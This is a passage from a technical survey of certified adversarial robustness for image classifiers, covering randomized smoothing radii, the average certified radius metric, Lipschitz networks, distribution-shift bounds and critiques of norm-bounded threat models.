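With more than two classes, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the top class and the runner-up. Most papers replace $p_B$ with $1 - p_A$, which is simpler but gives no certificate if $p_A$ is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with both shares still works in that case. With shares of 45 and 20 percent and $\sigma = 0.5$, this formula certifies a radius of 0.18.

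### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network. If the base network predicts another class on 1 percent of noisy copies, the vote stays the same within a distance of 1.16 from $x$, but an input that the base network labels differently may lie very close to $x$. Some researchers use accuracy under noise to predict the base network's radius, but the theorem does not support this.

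Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the guarantee is also probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues first ran the base network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. They then counted that class's votes among 100,000 new copies and computed a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. If the bound was above one half, they used it to calculate the radius, and otherwise they gave no certificate. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, using the bound instead of the observed vote share lowers the radius from 1.16 to just under 1.15.

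The finite number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $p$ at an error rate of $\alpha$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. For $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 for $\sigma = 0.5$. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 2.2.

Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1 percent makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this rate requires many more samples. The formula does not support the second claim, because lowering $\alpha$ to one in a million with the same 100,000 samples reduces the cap only from 1.9 to 1.8. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depended on $\alpha$.

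The time needed for sampling is a more serious problem. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the 50,000 images of the full test set at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours. Predicting without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier must still abstain when the vote is too close, which happened for 12 percent of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can make this happen more often by moving an input towards the edge of its certified ball, where the vote may be nearly tied.

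Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote share in a single run. They compare its predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of images and subtract a safety allowance from every later prediction. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's. However, the guarantee is weaker because it holds only for most inputs drawn from the same distribution as the separate images, so a distribution shift can invalidate the certified radius itself. Cohen and colleagues' certificate doesn't depend on the input distribution, because their method draws new samples around each input.

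### Dimension and noise level

An $\ell_2$ certificate implies a smaller $\ell_\infty$ certificate. Changing each of $d$ coordinates by $r$ produces an $\ell_2$ length of $r\sqrt d$, so an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt d$. For $R = 1.16$, that is about 5 of the 255 pixel levels on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and less than 1 level on an ImageNet image. No proof can improve this guarantee without more information about the network, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change with $\ell_2$ length greater than $R$, some base network has the same vote shares around $x$ but a different class wins the vote after that change.

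Higher resolution need not reduce the $\ell_\infty$ radius. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. The image can therefore tolerate about four times the noise, which makes $R$ four times larger. Since $\sqrt d$ also grows by a factor of four, the $\ell_\infty$ radius $R/\sqrt d$ stays about the same. Cohen and colleagues use this argument to justify larger values of $\sigma$ for larger images.

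For a given image size, more noise raises the multiplier $\sigma$ but lowers the vote share. Suppose an input is a single number and the base network predicts A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At 0, the certified radius is 0.85 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.48 for $\sigma = 1$. For $\sigma = 1.5$, more than half of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, and the smoothed classifier predicts B. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same effect in higher dimensions, where classes with narrow regions disappear as $\sigma$ grows. In its experiments, the average certified radius peaked at a $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 1.

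On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were 67 percent accurate with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57 percent with 0.5 and 44 percent with 1. They had trained the base networks on noisy images. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) found that smoothing does not work well without such training, but they also attribute part of the lost accuracy to it. They prove that beyond a certain noise level, a network trained this way cannot fit some labellings of its training data that it could fit without noise.

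### The average certified radius

Papers on smoothing often summarise a test set by its average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that a useless classifier can score well on it. Take a test set with two equally common classes. One classifier always predicts the first class, so it is right half the time and its vote is always unanimous. Another gives the correct class 90 percent of the vote on every input. With $\sigma = 1$ and 99.9 percent confidence, their averages depend on the number of noisy copies:

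| Noisy copies per input | Always predicts one class | 90% of the vote on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 100,000 copies, the first classifier reaches 1.9, while the second cannot exceed 1.28. The first therefore has the higher average, even though it gets half the inputs wrong.

The cause is that $\Phi^{-1}$ is very steep near 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that raising an input's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising another's from 0 to 0.76. An increase that leaves the share below 0.5 adds nothing. Training methods that aim for a high average can therefore raise it by neglecting difficult inputs.

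Sun and colleagues found this pattern in published methods. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, plain training on noisy images gave an average radius of 0.56, and the best of four later methods gave 0.76. But plain training classified more images correctly, and the later methods had lower vote shares on difficult images. Sun and colleagues then modified plain training to discard difficult images and concentrate on easy ones, and obtained the highest average radius reported on CIFAR-10 at the time. Their survey includes ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with a customised network. Seven of them based the claim on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

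They recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares instead. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy at any radius $r$ as the share of inputs on which the correct class has at least $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the vote.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best recent results for Lipschitz networks come from BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). Both certify $\ell_2$ radii without sampling. Hu and colleagues report these figures for CIFAR-10, where some networks also trained on artificial images from a generative model:

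| Network | Parameters | Artificial images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
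| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

When trained without artificial images, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one but has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. The artificial images helped more than the new architecture did. They added 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255, while LipNeXt, which is more than seven times as large, leads BRONet by 1.3 points when both are trained on the same kind of data.

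These radii are small. An $\ell_2$ change of 36/255 could alter one colour value by 36 levels, but if it is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it alters each value by less than one level. The figures therefore cannot be compared with those for certified training at $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2/255 or 8/255.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. The table also includes Cohen and colleagues' 2019 smoothed classifier for comparison.

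| Method | $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet with artificial images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Randomized smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt improves greatly on earlier Lipschitz networks but remains nearly 15 points behind the 2019 smoothing result from Cohen and colleagues. They tested only 500 images, but the gap is far larger than the sampling error for a test of that size. Their certificates are probabilistic and need 100,000 runs of the network per image, whereas LipNeXt needs one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that, in general, Lipschitz certificates can be ten times faster than smoothing or more, but often have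 smaller radii and allow fewer architectures.

Smoothing has also improved since 2019. Delattre and Cao describe a method in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The certificate remains valid because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base network. Neither needs retraining, so the classifier can be as large as the available computing power allows, but each of the 10,000 to 100,000 copies must pass through both.

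Certification still comes with lower accuracy. LipNeXt, which has 2 billion parameters, reaches 57.0 percent, well below the 70.6 percent of MobileNet, a small network with ordinary training that Weng and colleagues tested in 2018.

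## The case that larger radii also protect against distribution shift

A certified radius covers small changes to one input, and a distribution shift can consist of such changes across a whole population of inputs. In that case, certified accuracy on the original test set is a lower bound on accuracy on the shifted data. For larger shifts, such as heavy noise, the link between radii and accuracy depends on the shape of the decision boundary.

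### Shifts that move every input a short distance

Let $P$ be the distribution the test set comes from and $Q$ the new one. Suppose that every point of $Q$ can be paired with a point of $P$ that has the same true label and is less than $r$ away. The pairing must use each point of $P$ exactly as often as it occurs under $P$, because otherwise a few fragile points of $P$ could be paired with much of the new data.

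Now draw a pair at random. If the classifier is correct on the old point, and that point has a certified radius of at least $r$, the new point lies inside the certified ball, so the classifier is correct on it too. Hence

$$\text{accuracy on } Q \;\ge\; \text{certified accuracy on } P \text{ at } r.$$

The $W_\infty$ distance between two distributions is the length of the longest move in the best possible pairing:

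$$W_\infty(P,Q) = \inf_{\text{pairings}} \; \sup_{(x,\,x')} \|x'-x\|_p,$$

where only pairings that preserve the true label count. All distributions less than $r$ from $P$ form a $W_\infty$ ball, and certified accuracy at $r$ is a lower bound on accuracy for every one of them. If certified accuracy is 60 percent at 0.5, no shift that moves every point by less than 0.5 can push accuracy below 60 percent.

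Mangal and colleagues object that local guarantees cover only the inputs someone has checked. Certified accuracy on a random test set partly answers this objection because it estimates certified accuracy for the whole population, to within about one percentage point with 10,000 test inputs. The bound also requires only that a suitable pairing of old and new points exists, so the new points need not be altered copies of the old ones.

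If the radii are exact, no higher minimum is possible, because a shift could carry every input with a radius below $r$ just across its decision boundary and leave the others where they are. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for random changes within a ball. If any distribution of changes is allowed, including one that always makes the same change to a given input, accuracy under the worst distribution equals accuracy against the strongest possible attack. Robustness to an attacker therefore equals robustness to the worst shift of the same size.

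Most distribution shifts are milder than the worst case. Constant vibration or a drift in temperature affects all of a camera's images alike, while an attacker chooses a different change for each image. The same paper proves that worst-case accuracy is at least as high when the distribution of changes cannot depend on the input as when it can.

The condition on the pairing is hard to check from data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), the closest two of 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions were 1.25 apart. Someone who split these points into two datasets and paired them up would conclude that every point had moved by at least 1.25, although both datasets came from the same distribution. Evidence that points moved only a short distance therefore has to come from knowing how the shift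 arises, such as a limit on sensor error. Neighbouring video frames also form close pairs naturally, and adversarially trained networks have shown some gains on them.

### When some inputs move farther

A few inputs may move much farther than the rest, which makes the $W_\infty$ distance large. The bound can tolerate this if the average move is short. Markov's inequality states that if points move a distance $d$ on average, at most a share $d/r$ of them can move $r$ or farther. In the worst case, all of these points had certified partners and the classifier now gets them wrong, so

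$$\text{accuracy on } Q \;\ge\; \text{certified accuracy on } P \text{ at } r \;-\; \frac{d}{r}.$$

With $d = 0.05$ and $r = 0.25$, the bound loses up to 20 percentage points. The loss reaches 20 points if a fifth of the points move exactly 0.25 and the others do not move.

The bound holds at every $r$, so a user can choose the radius that gives the best guarantee. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10, which is 92.7 percent accurate on ordinary test images, has the following guarantees for an average $\ell_2$ move of 0.05:

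| Radius $r$ | Certified accuracy | Largest loss, $d/r$ | Guaranteed accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 35.4 points | 46.3% |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% | 17.7 points | 50.9% |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 11.8 points | 44.0% |

More information about the moves improves the bound. If their root mean square is $s$, Markov's inequality applied to the squared distances limits the loss to $s^2/r^2$, which is 4 percentage points for $s = 0.05$ and $r = 0.25$. If some pairs have different true labels, the guarantee also falls by their share.

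The ordinary Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that points must move, over all ways of pairing points in one with points in the other. Some methods train and certify networks directly for every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance.

These bounds are useful only when $d$ is well below $r$. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5 in $\ell_2$. At $r = 0.25$, $d/r$ would be about 22, so the bound guarantees nothing.

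### Gaussian noise and a flat boundary

Radii can still predict accuracy under such noise if the decision boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary is a plane at an $\ell_2$ distance $r$ from an image, and the true label stays the same under noise. As in the derivation of the randomized smoothing radius, only the noise perpendicular to the plane matters, so the error rate is

$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

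*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula to explain why adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary images. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 percent, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is more than 20 times farther away, at 5.5, because each of the image's 3,072 values adds to the length of the noise. With only three values, the typical noise length would be 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error.

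If the boundary is flat, a small increase in the radius greatly reduces errors. Doubling the radius from 0.23 to 0.47 cuts the error rate from 1 percent to about two in a million.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

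The formula can also miss a much closer error in another direction. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of copies with noise of $\sigma = 0.08$ "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack towards that label found one at 0.189. But an attack towards any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

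### What holds without a flat boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. If the error rate under noise is $\mu$, and $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and every other shape leaves noisy copies at least as close to an error. Conversely, if the median distance from noisy copies to the nearest error is $m$, then

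$$\mu \le \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right).$$

If noisy images lie far from the nearest misclassified input, the classifier is guaranteed to be accurate under that noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a median distance of 0.23 means the error rate is at most 1 percent.

A radius of 0.23 around the *clean* image does not guarantee a low error rate under noise. A classifier could be correct within 0.23 of the image and wrong everywhere else. Noise with a typical length of 5.5 would practically never land inside such a small ball, so the error rate would be almost 100 percent. Conversely, a classifier whose only errors lie in a tiny patch 0.01 away from the image has a radius of only 0.01, but noise would almost never hit the patch.

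Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The distances were already close to the limit set by each network's error rate, so these networks could become much more robust around noisy images only by making fewer errors in noise. Even with $\sigma = 0.6$, a median distance of more than 5 would require an error rate below $10^{-15}$.

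### Noise, corruptions and an exception on MNIST

If radii and noise errors are linked in practice, training for one should improve the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noisy images each increased both radii and accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10, though each method had a larger effect on the measure it targeted. They also tested several published defences that attacks had already broken, and none improved accuracy under noise. Accuracy under noise is much easier to measure than a radius, so checking it could have shown early that those defences were weak.

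The benefit extended to some other corruptions. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy was 76.3 percent with ordinary training, 80.9 percent with adversarial training and 81.2 percent with mild noise training. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 59 to 83 percent on one kind of noise and from 51 to 80 percent on images blurred as if through frosted glass. But it lowered accuracy from 90 to 73 percent on foggy images and from 92 to 77 percent on low-contrast images.

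Gains against noise can also be fragile. An ImageNet network trained on noise correctly classified 57 percent of images with the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise. Saving those noisy images as JPEG files, which barely changed their appearance, reduced its accuracy to 10 percent.

On MNIST, larger $\ell_\infty$ radii came with worse accuracy under noise. Adversarial training made a network much more robust to small $\ell_\infty$ changes, but that network was only 78.2 percent accurate under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to a single extreme value, the accuracies were 27.5 and 81.4 percent. Earlier work found that a network can resist small $\ell_\infty$ changes to these digits by thresholding each pixel, and that the adversarially trained network seems to do so. Ford and colleagues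 attribute the exception to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

### Concentration and the error rate

A related argument applies to the data distribution itself, without added noise. In a concentrated distribution, any region with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost every point. If a classifier's errors occupy such a region, most inputs are close to an error. A classifier for which most inputs are far from any error must therefore have a low error rate.

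Gilmer and colleagues proved such a result for points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, where the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. For an error rate of $\mu$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The limit exists because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator. Even a cap covering only 1 percent of the surface must reach almost to the equator, so most points are near the cap. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 percent and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

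One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet attacks found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. For three quite different architectures, the distances to errors were all close to the theoretical limit. A simpler network designed for the task and trained on 50 million points learned to separate the spheres perfectly, so errors were not inevitable.

On such data, a large average distance guarantees an error rate too low for a test set to measure. This would help with a shift that makes some inputs more common without adding new ones. If no region becomes more than 1,000 times as common, the error rate can grow at most 1,000-fold, for example from one in 10 million to one in 10,000.

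The argument is much weaker for images. MNIST digits vary mostly along a few directions, so errors can lie at one end of such a direction, far from most digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of MNIST and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent, the average distance from an image to an error was 1.3. Distances could therefore grow about fivefold without any improvement in test accuracy.

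*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates how concentrated image datasets are. It searches for a region of possible errors that contains a required share of the images but gains as few as possible when expanded by a distance $\epsilon$. The expanded region contains every image within $\epsilon$ of an error. The paper covers dense clusters of images with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as errors. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) instead searches for regions on one side of a plane, and finds ones that gain far fewer images when expanded.

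| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255 | Share of images that are errors | Share within 8/255 of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network, under attack | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, similar error rate | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, lower error rate | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The last three rows describe hypothetical classifiers that training may never produce. They show that concentration does not prevent larger radii on CIFAR-10, but it only weakly links those radii to the error rate. The fact that 6.3 percent of images lie within 8/255 of an error implies little more than that the error rate is at most 6.3 percent. The isoperimetric result for Gaussian noise still holds, because that noise is concentrated by construction.

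### Features that transfer to new tasks

Adversarial training may also help with shifts far larger than its training radius if it teaches a network more general features. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this on 12 new classification tasks. They trained networks on ImageNet with and without adversarial training, then adapted them to each task either by training only a linear classifier on the unchanged network's last internal layer (the fixed-feature setting) or by retraining the whole network.

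| New task | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, adversarial | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft types | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flower species | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

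The adversarially trained networks did better on average even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. The advantage was about 5 points with fixed features and less than 1 point after full retraining. The two CIFAR datasets accounted for more than half of the fixed-feature gain.

A larger training radius was not always better. The best $\ell_2$ radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most other tasks. Salman and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore changes of a certain size also ignores details of that size, and some tasks need those details. When they shrank all the images to CIFAR's resolution and then enlarged them, the other datasets showed almost the same pattern as CIFAR. They chose the best radius separately for each task, which requires labelled examples of that task.

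Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached similar conclusions from 14,400 retrained networks. The advantage of adversarial training was largest when few training images were available for the new task, and on the datasets least like ImageNet, those of house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters. Training against $\ell_2$ changes worked better than training against $\ell_\infty$ changes. An earlier study had found that a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes transferred worse to CIFAR than an ordinary one.

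One explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore features that do not help distinguish the classes. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, argues for this mechanism and finds that it helps when training data are scarce. Utrera and colleagues add that the adversarially trained networks rely more on shapes and less on textures, which may vary more between datasets.

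Robustness itself can also carry over to a new task. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared networks pretrained on ImageNet in different ways and found that those most vulnerable to attack on ImageNet also tended to be the most vulnerable on new tasks when only a new linear classifier was added. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a stronger result for a simplified model in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. After adversarial pretraining, a deep enough linear transformer can learn an unseen task of this kind from ordinary examples in its input, and in the limit its error under attack is the lowest any classifier could achieve.

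Most of this evidence comes from networks that were given labelled examples of the new task, but a network in use usually has none when the distribution shifts. Utrera and colleagues also tested networks without retraining them, on ImageNet pictures with altered textures. The adversarially trained network was 20.1 percent accurate and the ordinary one 11.4 percent.

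## The case that small radii leave out the shifts that matter

Critics of robustness radii accept the proofs but object that most input changes in real use are too large to fit in any ball that researchers can certify. They also argue that pixel distance is a poor guide to which changes should not affect the label. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is an early statement of this view. The paper is about security, but much of its argument also applies to distribution shift, because changes in weather or camera angle do not stay within a norm limit either.

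### Attackers who do not need to be subtle

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and possible actions. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same threat model, in which the attacker receives a random image from the data distribution and may change it by up to $\epsilon$ in some norm. They then asked which real attackers are limited in this way.

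"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what they can submit. Some must make changes that nobody could notice, some must only preserve the content of a given image, some can submit anything that looks innocent, some can submit anything that carries a certain message, and some have no constraint. The paper gives realistic examples for every kind except the first. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate it. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers must handle missing signs even without an attacker.

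An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the network misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and any defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified images makes it easier. The CIFAR-10 networks with certified training at 8/255 misclassify about 43 percent of unmodified test images, so the attacker would need two or three tries on average, compared with more than ten against a network with ordinary training.

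Gilmer and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network that nobody had broken within its $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. When they changed background pixels freely and left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also found errors by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six tries.

Google's image filters have faced attacks of this kind. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) built 22 alterations similar to those used against these filters, such as overlaid icons and colour patterns. They tuned each one to fool a classifier while leaving the content recognisable in at least 48 of 50 sample images. Adversarial training within an $\ell_p$ ball did not help against these alterations, but training on 19 of them improved accuracy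 on all eight ImageNet variants that the team tested.

### How far everyday changes move an image

Brightening an image by a tenth of the pixel range leaves its content easy to recognize but changes every value. If no value is clipped at the maximum, the change has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $0.1\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image.

Moving an object can change the pixels even more. If a digit 1 is drawn as a white stroke on black, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and 20 others white. This change has an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1, the entire pixel range.

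| Image | Change | $\ell_2$ size | $\ell_\infty$ size | Typical certified radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | brighter by 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 to 0.42 in $\ell_2$, up to 0.03 in $\ell_\infty$ |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | brighter by 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.1 | 0.14 to 3 in $\ell_2$ |
| Simple MNIST stroke | moved by one pixel | 6.3 | 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 in $\ell_\infty$ |

Brightening an image by 0.1 shifts its pixels by 25.5 of the 255 levels. The largest $\ell_2$ radii in the table allow a shift of only about 2 levels, and the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10 allows 8. Randomized smoothing could not cover the larger shift by adding more noise. Its radius is capped at $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000 noisy copies, so a radius of 38.8 would require noise with a standard deviation above 10 on images whose pixels range from 0 to 1.

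Strokes in real digits have softer edges than the stroke in this example, so the distances are somewhat smaller. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) plots these distances for an MNIST digit and concludes that small shifts and rotations can be large in every $\ell_p$ norm while hardly changing what a person sees.

An image outside the certified ball has no guarantee, but the network may still classify it correctly. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested a CIFAR-10 network on images shifted by up to 3 pixels in each direction. Random shifts lowered its accuracy only from 92.6 to 88.5 percent, although most of the shifted images would lie far outside any ball in the table. Adding rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered accuracy much more, particularly when the researchers tried 775 combinations of shift and rotation on each image and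 kept the worst result.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | Random shift and rotation | Worst of 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| Adversarial, in $\ell_\infty$ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| On the worst of 10 random shifts and rotations | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

Adversarial training in $\ell_\infty$ made almost no difference to robustness against shifts and rotations, except on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy under the worst combination of the two from 26.0 to 1.2 percent. Robustness to pixel changes therefore seems largely separate from robustness to shifts and rotations. Training directly on shifts and rotations helped far more, but it requires knowing in advance which changes to expect.

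### Why a larger ball does not solve the problem

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue that radii cannot be enlarged to include everyday changes, because a ball that large also contains images of other things. They replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which moved the image an $\ell_2$ distance of only 19. Brightening a photograph by 0.1 moves it twice as far. A classifier that gives the same label throughout a ball around the goldfinch photograph large enough to include the brightened version must therefore label the pineapple a goldfinch.

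Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give a similar example in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Removing a tennis ball from a picture takes an $\ell_2$ change of 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same picture measures 24.3. These images are hand-picked, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that the problem will arise in any dataset with small objects, since covering a small object changes few pixels.

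Studies of human judgement also find that pixel norms don't match how people perceive changes to images. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people compared original images with altered ones, where 50 percent would mean no preference. They preferred the altered image only 33 percent of the time after an ordinary attack with an average $\ell_\infty$ size of about 0.35, but more than 40 percent of the time after large changes to colour or texture. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested several measures and found that none matched the smallest changes people could notice.

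### When the true label changes inside the ball

Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives an input a different true label:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_p : x+\delta \text{ truly belongs to another class}\}.$$

If a correctly classified input has a certified radius larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the certificate proves that the classifier is wrong somewhere inside the ball. Tramèr and colleagues call these mistakes invariance-based adversarial examples. The prediction stays the same as at the original input even though the true label has changed, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

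A search for changed predictions cannot find mistakes where the correct label changes but the prediction does not. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier that tells two concentric spheres apart but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost always right on random test points. But increasing only the ignored coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, and the prediction stays the same and is now wrong. Moving the point around the inner sphere never changes the prediction, so an attack restricted to that sphere would find nothing.

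Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved large radii. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a digit with a different label. It rotated, shifted or stretched that digit to line up with the original, then changed the original towards it as far as the $\ell_\infty$ limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label.

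| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Altered by | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

They then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at a radius of 0.4. The network gave the original label for 96 percent of the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, but it agreed with people on only 63 percent. It agreed with people on 12 percent of the hand-altered digits. The proof was correct, but it used the original digit's label throughout the ball, and that label was no longer right for many of the altered digits.

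Ordinary networks make some of these mistakes too, but networks trained to be robust make more. On the digits that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network's output matched the new label 33 percent of the time, and an adversarially trained network's never did. These figures come from a few dozen images at most, but the difference is expected, because a network that is robust to every change of up to 0.3 has to keep the old label.

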